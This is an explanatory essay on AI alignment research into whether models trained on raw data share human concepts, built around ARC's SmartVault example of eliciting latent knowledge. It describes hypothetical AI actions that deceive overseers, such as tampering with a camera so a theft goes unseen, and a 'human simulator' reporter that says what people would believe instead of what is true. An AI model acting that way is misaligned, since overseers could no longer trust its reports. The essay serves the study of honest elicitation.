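# Do predictors trained on raw world data share human concepts?

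## What is being asked, and why does it matter for getting honest answers from an AI?

A model that predicts data well must represent something about the world that produced the data. People represent that world in terms of objects, people, places and causes. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, do not yet know whether machine-learning models do the same, or whether doing so depends on learning from human language. The question matters most when someone wants to ask a model about things that nobody can check directly.

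*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the usual example. An AI system protects a diamond from thieves by operating the sensors and actuators in a building called the SmartVault. The system relies on a predictor, a model trained to predict data. Given the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, the predictor predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good by human standards. Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look perfect.

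To predict correctly that the camera will keep showing a diamond after such a trick, the predictor has to reflect the trick somewhere in its computation. A predictor's latent knowledge is information like this, which it has inferred about the world but does not show in its output.

Now suppose the vault had two predictors. One learned from written accounts of burglaries, such as police files, insurance claims and crime novels. The other learned only from camera footage, door sensors and voltage readings. The written accounts often use the words "diamond", "fake" and "stolen", and whether the stone is gone affects which sentence comes next. The camera predictor's training data contained no text, so it developed whatever categories helped it forecast the footage and readings, and these may or may not include the concept of a diamond. The set of basic concepts in which a person or a model represents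 the world is called its ontology. The worry is that the camera predictor's ontology overlaps too little with ours for a question about the diamond to correspond clearly to anything in it.

The SmartVault's predictor is trained on camera data, but most of what researchers know about the insides of neural networks concerns models trained on text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that the field's methods were developed mostly on language models. Encouraging results about language models may therefore not apply to the predictor in the thought experiment.

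### Direct translators and human simulators

The obvious way to extract latent knowledge is to train a reporter, a component that answers questions from the predictor's internal state. Developers would train it on situations where people are sure of the answer, such as when a weak AI system is running the vault and any tampering is clumsy. They would then hope that it also answers honestly in situations that people cannot judge.

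Christiano and colleagues show how this can fail in a simplified picture where the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a network of variables, with arrows marking which depend on which, in which observing some variables changes the probabilities of the rest. The human's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for each point (x, y, z) in space, recording what is there. A direct translator is a reporter that finds the diamond among these points and sets the human's variable to match. A human simulator is a reporter that takes only the actions and the predicted video, runs the human's inference on them, and answers with what a person watching would believe.

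| What happens in the vault | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (in training) | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy theft (in training) | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Theft behind a deceived camera (after training) | Diamond | No | Yes |

The two reporters give the same answers on the training cases, so they have the same loss (the error score that training reduces), and the data don't favour the honest reporter. If the people labelling the data sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces those mistakes.

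Better data solve only part of the problem. A trusted person could operate the vault, tamper with it in ways that other people would miss, and label the results truthfully. That rules out a reporter that imitates a naive observer, but not one that imitates an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. If the AI system later exploits some fact about transistors that no human knows, the second reporter misses it too.

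*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses the distinction as the starting point for a method of training language models. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that a training strategy cannot guarantee an honest agent if it is indifferent between agents that are all robustly capable, even when every evaluation during training is correct. The proof assumes that the developer and the agent agree on the variables that make up the world, so the problem of honesty exists even when they share concepts. ARC described the core difficulty in its report as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

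### How two ontologies can differ

An AI system might use lower-level concepts than people do, representing the world as atoms and empty space where humans think about solid objects and liquids. Christiano and colleagues find this possibility useful for building simple examples, but they do not consider it very likely. They add that it would be one of the easier cases to handle, since scientists could trace how the lower-level structures make up the familiar ones.

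A system might also use higher-level concepts. It might make long-range forecasts from principles about memes and sociology that never refer to what any individual believes or wants. Similarly, a vault predictor could forecast footage from regularities in how break-ins unfold, without a variable for the diamond's position. Facts about individuals or diamonds would follow from the system's principles, but someone would have to derive them.

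Christiano and colleagues worry most about a "messy" mismatch, in which the predictor's picture of the world is not cleanly higher-level or lower-level than ours, and perhaps is not even a set of abstractions. It might consist of rules of thumb about how to reason, tangled up with beliefs about particular things, or of many correlations that capture real regularities without any hierarchy. Their main support is that much of what goes on inside language models looks unfamiliar. They admit that they lack the language to describe such cases, which makes the worry hard to test. An experimenter could find tidy human concepts in part of a network and still miss a mess in the rest, or could fail to find them because the tool was poor.

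Some mismatches between an AI system's concepts and ours do no harm. Suppose the system represents the world as constantly changing physical fields, and someone asks whether this is the same chair as a minute ago. The right answer is still yes if the two views look alike because the chair was left undisturbed, and no if somebody swapped in a lookalike. But if people believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, and the system's model contains viruses, it is unclear what a correct reply about miasma would be. Christiano and colleagues set such cases aside and ask only for right answers to questions that already have a clear meaning.

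### Why distance makes translation expensive

Since the two reporters tie on the training data, a developer needs some other reason for training to pick the translator. One idea is to penalise complexity, so that training minimises

total score = loss + λ × complexity,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. With the losses equal, the simpler reporter wins.

A penalty on complexity favors the translator over the human simulator only if the predictor's ontology is close enough to the human one. The translator needs a definition of each human concept in terms of the predictor's variables, so its complexity grows with the gap between the ontologies. The human simulator needs a whole model of how people understand the world, but the complexity of that model is fixed. If the predictor has a variable that tracks the diamond, the translator can simply look it up. If the predictor instead represents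 the world as molecules, atoms or fields, each deeper level makes the definition of "a diamond on the pedestal" longer. Past some point the translator becomes more complex than the human simulator, and the penalty selects the wrong reporter. Christiano and colleagues concede that this progression through levels of physics is unrealistic and could not go on forever, but they expect other kinds of mismatch to have a similar effect.

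"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes penalising computing time as more promising. The human simulator has to run inference through the human's entire model to answer a single question, whereas the translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done. This advantage shrinks if the predictor's net is enormous (the paper mentions 10¹³ variables) and each answer requires reading a large part of it. The paper leaves this approach open.

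Christiano and colleagues are reasoning about the worst case, so they count a training method as a failure if they can describe one plausible predictor that defeats it, however improbable. They did not claim to know how common large mismatches would be, and they were unsure whether matching the two ontologies made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. Experiments are needed to find out how much the ontologies of real predictors differ from those of real people.

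### Three questions that get run together

"Does the predictor share our concepts?" can mean at least three things.

Asking whether a predictor shares a human concept can mean asking whether it contains the concept at all. One sign of knowledge that Christiano and colleagues list is a feature of the computation that reliably varies with the thing in the world and improves the predictions because it does so. The predictor with a variable for every point in space would probably have such a feature, although no single variable in it stands for the diamond.

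It can also mean asking whether the concept is easy to find. In the best case, a single artificial neuron tracks the diamond, and a researcher can read its value. In the worst case, the procedure for extracting "diamond" is more complicated than the predictor itself, and may be constructing the concept from the predictor's information rather than finding it there. Sutter and colleagues (2025), whom Barez and colleagues cite, showed that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to whatever causal model the researcher has in mind.

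The question can also mean whether the predictor's answers in words would use the concept. A predictor might track the diamond with a single neuron while the reporter attached to it computes its answers from the predicted video. This meaning is the one that matters for honest answers, and none of the common tests for shared concepts addresses it directly. They give evidence about whether the concept is present and, to a degree, how easy it is to find.

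### How researchers test for shared concepts

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen property from a network's internal activity. In the simplest version, the activity is a list of numbers h, and the probe computes Wh + b, with W and b fitted to labelled examples. If it predicts the label well on new examples, h contains information about the property. A powerful probe may work out the property itself rather than read it from h, so careful researchers prefer simple probes and compare them with probes trained on random labels. Even a simple probe can find information that the model never uses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes results on a synthetic task which suggest that models encode properties incidentally. One remedy is to delete the probe's direction from h and see whether the model's performance drops, though a model with a second copy of the information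 may perform as well as before. There is no similar remedy for another weakness, which *Probing Classifiers* (2021) stresses. Researchers must define the property in advance, so probes look only for concepts that people have already thought of. A probe for "diamond present" is also itself a small reporter, and if its labels come only from cases where the camera can be trusted, it may have learned to detect "diamond on screen" instead.

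Sparse autoencoders need no labels. They split a network's activity h into many features by learning a large dictionary D of directions such that h ≈ Dz, where z is a list of numbers that are mostly zero, so few features are active at once. In principle this can reveal concepts that nobody was looking for, but the dictionary is not unique. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers repeat the training with a different random starting point, often fewer than half of the features stay the same, and rare features are the least stable. A general feature can also be inactive when a narrower one responds instead. For example, a feature for "starts with S" may not respond to "short" because another feature responds to that word alone. Someone who checked only the general feature would wrongly conclude that the network does not represent "short" as starting with S.

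The features come without names, so people (or language models standing in for them) name each one by looking at the inputs that activate it most. If those inputs are all pictures of borzois, the feature is called a "borzoi detector". Barez and colleagues point out that such labels may reflect a subjective choice, and that a description can sound right without matching what the feature does in the network's later computation. A feature that tracks something people have no word for is likely to be given the nearest word they do have or be classed as uninterpretable, and either way the network's ontology looks more human than it is.

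The last method compares judgements of similarity. A person sees three objects and picks the odd one out; *VICE* (2022) gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. The largest collection in common use, THINGS, holds 4.7 million such judgements on 1,854 objects by 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). A network can take the same test without using language. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), the researchers multiplied the network's activity for each pair of pictures, entry by entry, and summed the results. They counted the pair with the highest total as most similar and the third picture as the network's odd one out. Guessing gives 33% agreement with people, and *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) puts the ceiling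 at about 67%, because people disagree with one another on many triplets, so a score of 50% is about halfway between chance and the ceiling.

The score doesn't show why a choice was made. A person and a network may both reject the flamingo, the person because it is alive and the network because it is pink. Human judgments of similarity also change with context and can depend on the order of comparison, as Tversky argued in 1977 in work that *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) takes up. The sum for a pair of pictures is the same in either order and whatever else is in view. People also already have names for all the objects, which run from aardvark to zucchini, so a network could score well on them and still sort the rest of the world differently from people.

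## Does a model trained on human text take over human concepts?

Researchers who expect AI systems to share human concepts usually have language models in mind, and the training data are their main reason. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text that somebody wrote. According to the inheritance argument, a model that does this well takes over the concepts the writer used. The argument has four premises:

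1. People organise what they write by their own concepts.
2. A model predicts their writing better if it represents those concepts.
3. Training finds the representations that improve prediction.
4. The model does its own reasoning with the representations that training found.

Suppose a thief in a crime novel replaces a diamond with cut glass, and forty pages later a jeweller examines the stone. A model can predict what she finds if it has kept track of the swap, but not if it has only learned which words tend to occur near "jeweller". Training on a huge amount of text with many such passages should favour a representation of real and fake diamonds. Most of the disagreement is about whether the model would use that representation to work out something no novelist ever described.

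### What text leaves out

Writers sort the world into kinds, causes and motives, so much of the structure in their text comes from their concepts. But they leave out a lot of what they know. For example, few people describe how a wet stone feels, because readers who have held one don't need the description.

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people on about 4,442 words. Grounding here means a connection, through the senses and the body, between words and the things they refer to. The data included the Glasgow Norms, a collection of word ratings by 829 people. The models recovered the parts of human concepts that do not depend on sensing or moving, but not the parts that do.

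A preprint of the same work, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), covered emotion, salience, mental visualisation, sensory experience and motor experience. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both agreed strongly with people outside the sensory and motor domains, but less so within them. GPT-4 came closer to people than GPT-3.5 did, which the researchers linked to its additional training on images. The benefit also appeared in related dimensions, such as touch and how easily a word calls up a mental picture. The two models differ in other ways too, so images alone may not explain the improvement.

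The concepts that text conveys well may be the ones a developer most wants in the SmartVault. "Stolen", "fake" and "deceived" have little to do with how anything looks or feels. A predictor trained on camera footage would get plenty of information about surfaces and movement but none of the vocabulary of ownership. Xu and colleagues did not test such a predictor, but their results make it risky to assume that one kind of data can replace the other.

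Web text also includes a good deal of material not organised by human concepts, such as server logs, price tables and long strings of product codes. A model that predicts this material well may have found regularities that no writer had in mind.

### Evidence that the concepts are there

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) studied the internal representations that language models form when they infer concepts from material in the prompt. The representations converged on a common structure that did not depend on the context. This structure predicted human judgments well and resembled activity patterns in the human brain. Since the models had learned only by predicting text, the paper concludes that important aspects of human concepts can develop without contact with the physical world.

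*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of giving the odd-one-out test to language models, including some that also accept images. The researchers collected 4.7 million judgments, as many as in the largest human collection. They then scored each object on 66 dimensions that together captured which objects the models treated as similar. The dimensions made sense to people and corresponded to activity in brain areas that respond to bodies, places and faces. The researchers describe the models' representations as fundamentally similar to human ones but not identical.

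The 66 dimensions summarise the models' choices, so they describe behaviour and are weaker evidence about the inside of a model than they may sound. A language model was trained on a lot of text about flamingos and suits, and it could pick the odd one out by predicting what a person would pick. We would expect human-like answers from a model that shares our concepts, but also from one that has only learned a lot about how we use them.

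Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, studied taxonomic knowledge, such as the knowledge that a dog is a canine, a mammal and an animal. They compared the behaviour and internal representations of seven language models with those of versions of the same models trained further on images and text. If text alone gives a model only a patchy grasp of kinds of things, training on images as well should improve it.

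The main test was text-only. The researchers took yes-or-no questions about photographs, replaced each photograph with a written description of the scene, and made words in the questions more general, so that a question about a dog became one about a mammal. Each question had four variants, each naming an unrelated kind of thing, and a model got credit only if it answered all five correctly, which would happen about 3% of the time with random guessing. The test contained 148,020 questions about 1,342 scenes. The version with image training did better in six of the seven pairs.

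Yet the image training had barely changed the models' knowledge of the taxonomy. When the researchers asked directly whether a cat is a feline, or whether a cat is a vehicle, most of the text-only models did about as well as their counterparts. The researchers also measured how similar each model's internal representations of different concepts were to one another. The order of these similarities was nearly the same in each text-only model and its counterpart, with a correlation of at least 0.95 for every pair of models, where 1 would mean exactly the same order.

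Qin and colleagues conclude that the extra training helped the models apply knowledge they already had from text. They also found early signs that the benefit was greatest where a thing looks like other members of its category. Training on images usually includes captions and questions, so the images may not account for all of the benefit. Text alone had evidently been enough to teach the taxonomy, since the text-only models could state it when asked. But those models failed to apply it to many questions in plain English where a person would have used it.

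### Does the model reason with the concepts it has?

A more radical possibility is that the model doesn't rely on human concepts at all. One reason to suspect this is that predicting a writer is a different task from being the writer. A police officer can write down a licence plate by looking at the car. A model that predicts the officer's report has to estimate the plate from the rest of the page, perhaps from the car's age and the town where the owner lives. The officer never faced that problem and has no concepts for solving it. Such cases are common in text because people mostly write about things they have already seen or found out. Some critics of the inheritance argument therefore think it would be surprising if training produced a human way of thinking.

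An idealised predictor with unlimited computing power could consider every program that could have produced its data and give more weight to shorter programs. It would predict human writing extremely well, and some of its programs would probably contain detailed simulations of human beings, with all their concepts. But no human being thinks by searching through all possible programs, so the predictor would model human concepts while using a method of reasoning nothing like ours.

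In 2021, Christiano and colleagues left open whether real language models, which have limited computing power, take over human concepts. They thought the models might mostly use human concepts that researchers had not yet identified. They thought it also possible that the models do at least some of their thinking in alien ways that have no short explanation, and that they will become harder to understand as they reach and surpass human abilities. It would then become less and less clear whether a model's words express its own beliefs or only predict what a person would say.

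Some contributors to AI forums think this worry is badly mistaken. They argue that training on human text is a form of distillation, a standard technique in which one network learns to reproduce another's outputs and comes to approximate it. Since human brains produce human text, they regard a language model as a distillation of the part of the brain that handles language. They say that language models share many human biases and limitations, and they cite many studies in which the models' internal activity helps predict recordings from people's brains. One of them adds that physics leaves any learner only a narrow range of efficient solutions, an idea close to the natural abstraction hypothesis. He doesn't conclude that language models are safe, since people share most of their concepts and still come into conflict.

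The comparison with distillation is loose, however. In ordinary distillation the copy receives the same inputs as the original, whereas a language model receives only the officer's report of the car, not what the officer saw. Sceptics in the same discussions also pointed out that the brain studies mainly compare language models with the brain areas that process language. Planning a burglary or working out how a camera could fail also involves other areas, and similar processing of sentences does not guarantee similar processing of anything else. Still, the studies make it hard to maintain that language models are entirely alien.

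### Knowledge that never reaches language

The machine-learning researcher Collin Burns took up a related problem in 2022, when he explained how a method called contrast-consistent search might help with advanced AI. The method looks for a model's beliefs without using human labels. Researchers give the model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with the answer "no". A probe reads the model's internal activity and assigns each answer a probability of being correct, p(yes) and p(no). Training adjusts the probe to minimise

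(p(yes) + p(no) − 1)² + min(p(yes), p(no))².

The squared sum is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for answers that contradict each other. The term with the minimum stops the probe from settling on 50% for everything. Averaged over a range of question sets, the probe was about 4% more accurate than the model's own answers. (Burns and his co-authors did use the correct answers to decide which end of the probe's scale meant "true".)

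Burns was mainly interested in much stronger models. He imagined one that predicts news articles from their publication dates and becomes good at predicting future articles. It would have to know things about the world that no journalist knows. But it might never work out whether a sentence someone gives it is true, because doing so might not help it predict anything. Its superhuman beliefs would then have no connection to language. Burns compared this with MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, whose superhuman concepts are not tied to words either.

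He also worried about a problem that resembles the human simulator. Representing what a person would say is true helps a model predict text, so a probe might find that representation instead of the model's own representation of what is true.

Burns thought that both problems could be solved. Given a series of questions that the model can answer and people cannot, each followed by the correct answer, a good predictor should continue the pattern. To do that, it has to represent which answers are correct. Questions that no person can answer could also help to distinguish the model's own beliefs from its representation of what people would say, since the beliefs should be confident while the representation of people's answers should stay near 50%. Burns estimated a roughly 75–80% chance that future models will represent the truth of claims beyond human knowledge in an accessible way, or that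 developers could easily get them to.

One reply put the odds at better than even. Its writer worried most about beliefs unconnected to language, especially in models with no human text to anchor them, and wanted to know whether the method would work on Go policies, which are networks that choose moves in the board game Go. These networks can learn without any text. When they do, the first premise of the inheritance argument is false, because no writer organised the data. The same is true of the vault predictor trained on camera footage. The writer also thought the result would depend on whether the truth is simpler to read out of a model than the answer that would score best in training. The same comparison determines whether developers get a direct translator or a human simulator when they penalise complexity. Researchers have since searched for concepts in AlphaZero, another game-playing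 program, and *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero* connects that work with Burns's approach.

Contrast-consistent search has not held up well. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, a Google DeepMind paper, proves that arbitrary features, not only knowledge, satisfy the method's consistency condition. It also reports experiments in which unsupervised methods found another prominent feature of the text instead of knowledge.

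A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose a network represents ten claims, each along its own axis, with the claim at +1 and its negation at −1. A probe passes the consistency test if it gives each claim and its negation opposite labels, regardless of which one it labels "true". There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such labelings, and only one gets all ten claims right. Another might match what members of some political party believe. Real networks probably do not store each claim on a separate axis, but they may well group claims by who tends to believe them, which would leave similar wrong labelings available to a probe.

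Later work without human labels has been more encouraging. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues including Burns, introduced a method for drawing skills out of language models. The method did about as well as training on human labels at recognising common misconceptions, checking solutions to maths problems and judging which responses are helpful. A chat assistant trained with it from the base version of Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's language models, also outperformed a similar assistant trained with human supervision. If a model needs no labels to pick out correct or helpful answers, it probably had a usable representation of correctness or helpfulness already. But people can judge the answers in all of these tasks, so the results provide little evidence about models that know something the writers of their training text did not.

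### How much the argument establishes

Models trained on text contain human concepts, and many of these are easy to access, which removes one obstacle to honest answers. For Christiano and colleagues, a model understands a question if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what its terms mean. A capable language model can plausibly do this for "diamond" and "still in the room", but the camera predictor has no comparable way to learn what the words mean. However well the language model understood the question, though, a human simulator attached to it would still give the wrong answer about a well-hidden theft.

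The evidence does not show that a language model does all its reasoning in human concepts. Most of the experiments test only for concepts that people already have, so they reveal little about what else the model uses. A model could use its representation of a fake diamond whenever it writes about fake diamonds, and still estimate the likely course of a burglary from regularities that nobody has named. Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards results instead of resemblance to human text, could move the model's reasoning further from human concepts.

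## Would any good predictor of the same world arrive at the same concepts?

The SmartVault's camera predictor has no text to learn human concepts from, but its footage comes from the same world that people write about. Solid things keep their shape, and a stone that was on the pedestal a second ago is usually still there. If regularities like these lead every good predictor to a concept of an object, the lack of text may not matter much. This idea underlies the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that the structure of the world leads very different learners to the same high-level concepts.

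In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, the alignment researcher claims that many kinds of minds will converge on roughly the same abstractions, and that these are mostly the ones people use. He proposes that they come from information that stays relevant at a distance. For example, someone across the room can see where a water bottle is, but noise wipes out the details of its molecules' motion long before they could affect anything that far away.

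Convergence among predictors would not be enough to solve the vault problem, because they might all share a set of concepts that differs from ours. A question about the diamond would then be equally hard to put to any of them.

The hypothesis also offers a rival explanation for the human concepts in language models. Any good learner may form these concepts from information about the world, which language models happen to get from human writing. Experiments on language models can't easily tell whether the models formed the concepts this way or copied them from human writers, since text contains both human concepts and facts about the world.

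Wentworth's favourite evidence is that babies learn a word like "apple" from one or two examples. There are about 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort million-bit images into apples and non-apples, so a learner with no expectations about which sortings are likely would need around 2^1,000,000 labelled examples. Babies must therefore have a short list of candidate concepts before they hear the word. But babies have the same kind of brain as the adults who teach them, so the list could come from human biology rather than from the world.

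### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote in 2022 that an AI system's thinking is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, took this as a rejection of the natural abstraction hypothesis and considered what would follow if Yudkowsky were right. Instructions would fail, because the system could not faithfully represent what the words meant. A system with the goal of preserving humans would preserve whatever fitted its own concept of a human, which might not include us. Wentworth thought a 99% chance of doom would be reasonable in such a world, but put the probability that Yudkowsky was basically right about this at about 10–20%.

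He called this version of the story oversimplified. He thought it more realistic to expect that a faithful translation of human concepts exists but is very long in the system's internal language. Christiano and colleagues meant the same kind of length when they argued that an ontology far from the human one makes the direct translator more complex than the human simulator.

Yudkowsky's reply in the comments was milder than the 2022 statement. He expected an AI system's ontology to match ours noticeably on "the purely predictive aspects of the natural world", and he would not be surprised to find that it had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expected less agreement about affordances (what a thing allows an agent to do) and actions, and the least about what he called reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on the mind that uses them.

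His example was "easy to understand". Easiness is not in the environment, and a system with nothing like human effort may have no such concept. It might instead have categories for how well each of seven kinds of method works on a problem, or only a distinction between what it can and cannot predict. He granted that "easy to understand" might be general enough to have a counterpart. He regarded human values and corrigibility, roughly a system's willingness to let people correct it, as heavily reflective. He thought most people fail to notice this because they project the concept's boundary onto the environment.

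He also doubted that machine learning can reliably point a system at a goal its builders choose, even one with a short translation, and he guessed that this doubt accounted for more of the disagreement. Wentworth doubted that guess, because he does not expect current training methods to do this either.

On Yudkowsky's own account, a camera predictor could well have something like our concept of where a stone is. His objection is stronger for questions such as whether a visitor who picked up the stone was stealing it.

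### What two good predictors must have in common

Good predictions alone do not guarantee shared concepts. Two models can make exactly the same testable predictions and have radically different internal structures. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) traces this problem to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes two agents who predict the same series of numbers equally well. One treats the numbers as rolls of a biased die, while the other uses a large neural network. Someone who inspects the network may not find anything labelled "bias".

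Wentworth and Lorell asked when one agent can be sure that the other's model nevertheless contains its concept. Their theorem is about latent variables, which are variables that a model uses to explain the data but does not observe directly. The bias of the die is one. Suppose the data come in two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as two batches of rolls or two regions of a picture. A latent variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

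- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, the two parts are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

*Natural Latents: The Concepts* illustrates this with a drawing. Someone draws random green and purple lines and sends a friend only the green ones. The friend adds purple lines of their own. The green lines satisfy redundancy because anyone can read them off either picture. They satisfy mediation because they are all the pictures share, so someone who already knows them learns nothing more about one picture from seeing the other.

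Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Alice's model contains a natural latent. Bob's model contains a variable that may be very strange but fully accounts for the connection between the two parts. By the theorem, Bob's variable determines Alice's. Nothing connects X₁ and X₂ once Bob's variable is known, so it must determine whatever they have in common. That includes the value of Alice's variable, which can be worked out from either part alone.

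The converse also holds. Bob can choose X₁ as his variable, since nothing about X₁ remains uncertain once he knows it. If Alice's variable can't be computed from X₁, then it can't be computed from Bob's variable. The same argument applies if Bob chooses X₂. So Alice is guaranteed a translation from any variable Bob might pick only if her own variable is a natural latent. When both agents use natural latents, each latent can be computed from the other.

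If Alice is a person and Bob is a predictor, the theorem implies that any human concept that meets the conditions is a function of the predictor's variables. That function is a direct translator for the concept, which is part of what a developer wants.

### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose someone flips a coin 2,000 times and its bias, the probability of heads, is unknown. Let X₁ be the first thousand flips and X₂ the second thousand. Mediation holds exactly because the flips are independent given the bias.

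Redundancy holds approximately. If the true bias is p, the share of heads in n flips has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a nearly fair coin and a thousand flips, this is √(0.25/1,000), or about 0.016, so either batch gives the bias to within a couple of percentage points. Another agent who predicts the flips equally well must have something in their model that determines the bias to about that accuracy, even if they have never thought about biased coins. This isn't guaranteed to the fourth decimal place, because the two batches would give different answers there.

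Wentworth and Lorell measure the approximation in bits, using a simpler variable, whether heads outnumber tails in the first batch. They treat every bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand, so the answer starts as a toss-up, with one bit of uncertainty. Seeing the second batch reduces the average uncertainty to 0.058 bits, nearly all of it from coins so close to fair that the batches may disagree. The theorem's bound is twice this figure, so any variable that accounts for the link between the batches leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the answer.

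With only two flips, one in each part, the guarantee disappears. The flips match two-thirds of the time, so seeing one leaves about 0.92 bits of uncertainty about the other. The limit is twice that, 1.84 bits, which is useless for a question that had only one bit of uncertainty to begin with. An agent can also predict the flips just as well without the concept of bias, by believing that the first is equally likely to be heads or tails and that the second repeats it with probability two-thirds. Someone who reasons about an unknown bias gives exactly the same odds for every outcome.

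A concept becomes unavoidable when the world repeats the evidence for it in many places. A camera predictor sees the same stone from frame to frame and in many patches of each frame, so the evidence pins down the stone's position, much as two thousand flips pin down a coin's bias. Predictors have more room to differ on a concept that depends on a single unrepeated clue, as they do on the bias of a coin flipped only twice.

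### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem assumes that the two agents make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and divide the data into those parts in the same way, though they may disagree about other things. In the SmartVault, the important case is a well-hidden theft, where the predictor and a person watching the footage no longer expect the same things. The theorem could still establish a shared concept of a diamond from ordinary days in the vault, when both make the same predictions, but it doesn't guarantee that the predictor keeps using the same variable during the theft.

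Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be computed from each part of the data and the parts are independent once that quantity is known. Most real cases are approximate, and the guarantee weakens as the errors add up. For a thousand rolls of a die, the bound is poor if each roll is a separate part, and much better if the rolls are split into two batches of five hundred.

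The definition has a looser version, in which the latent variable may contain irrelevant random noise. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to show that wherever a loose natural latent exists, a strict one exists nearby, partly because the loose kind is easier to look for in real data. They announced a proof in 2025, titled *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and then withdrew it in an update to their online version of *Natural Latents*. Lorell (2025) reports that Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had shown that a result about resampling was wrong, and proves a similar result with a different measure of error in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. A new proof replaced the withdrawn one in August 2026. The translation theorem did not depend on whether a strict latent exists near every loose one, but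 the number of real cases it covers might depend on that.

The theorem does not restrict how the predictor stores the variable, which is its most serious gap for someone who wants to question a predictor. Bob could satisfy the theorem by memorising the first thousand flips in order. His model would determine the bias, but only someone who knew to count the heads could recover it. He could also scramble the list with a secret code. Wentworth conceded in the AXRP interview that a system can behave optimally while it encrypts everything on the way in and decrypts it on the way out, so that what happens in between looks like noise.

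A network might also store the coin's bias in pieces. One group of units could track heads in the early flips and another could respond to long runs of tails, while each group also does something unrelated. Such a representation is fractured, because the concept is split up, and entangled, because the pieces are mixed with other things. The network's output could still be identical to that of a network with a single unit for the bias. A simple probe might fail on the fractured network, or succeed on familiar sequences of flips and fail on unusual ones where the pieces no longer match. The feature for "starts with S" that doesn't activate on "short" looks like a mild case of this in a language model, though the sparse autoencoder may have introduced the split.

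Wentworth expects real training to avoid the worst of these possibilities. A system that can pass on only limited information does best to keep only what it needs, and a natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for the link between the parts. A system that must cope with missing or corrupted inputs should rely on what it can recover from many places, and a natural latent is also the largest variable that can be recovered in this way. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him, mentioned that networks can memorise random labels for images made of random pixels but take longer to do so than to learn real images, which fits this expectation.

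These reasons suggest a tendency but don't amount to a proof. In *The Plan* (2025), his yearly research update, Wentworth wrote that natural latents reveal a lot about what information a system must pass around and much less about how it represents that information. He described the study of how networks store the structure of their environment as wide open. So the theorem helps us judge whether a concept is present, but it hardly helps us judge how easy the concept is to find.

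### Mapping one ontology onto another

One could also search for the best available translation without requiring a guarantee. Peter de Blanc tried this in his 2011 paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, which considers an AI system whose goal is written in terms of a world model that it later replaces. For example, a system might be supposed to keep a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If its new model is a quantum one with no atoms in it, its definition of temperature no longer applies.

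De Blanc treated each ontology as a finite list of hidden states, with tables giving the probability of moving from one state to another after each action and the probability of each observation in each state. He then looked for two maps, φ from the new states to the old and another from the old states to the new. With a good pair of maps, one can approximately predict the effect of an action in the new model by translating the current state into the old model, applying the action there and translating the result back. The same should work in the other direction. The method adjusts the maps to minimize the sum of the errors from these round trips in both directions and the errors in predicted observations.

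His test case was an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that there are five positions. The best map between the old and new positions, from ten runs of a simple search, matched the ends to the ends and divided the new middle position almost equally between the two old inner ones. Under this map, the goal was still to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

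De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It works only for finite-state models in which the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and it requires too much computation for large ontologies. It also starts from complete tables of the states in both models. Nobody has such a table for a trained network, and extracting one would mean solving much of the original problem. The search also returns the best map it can find even when the new ontology has no real counterpart for an old concept, and a developer would have to check the remaining error to notice this.

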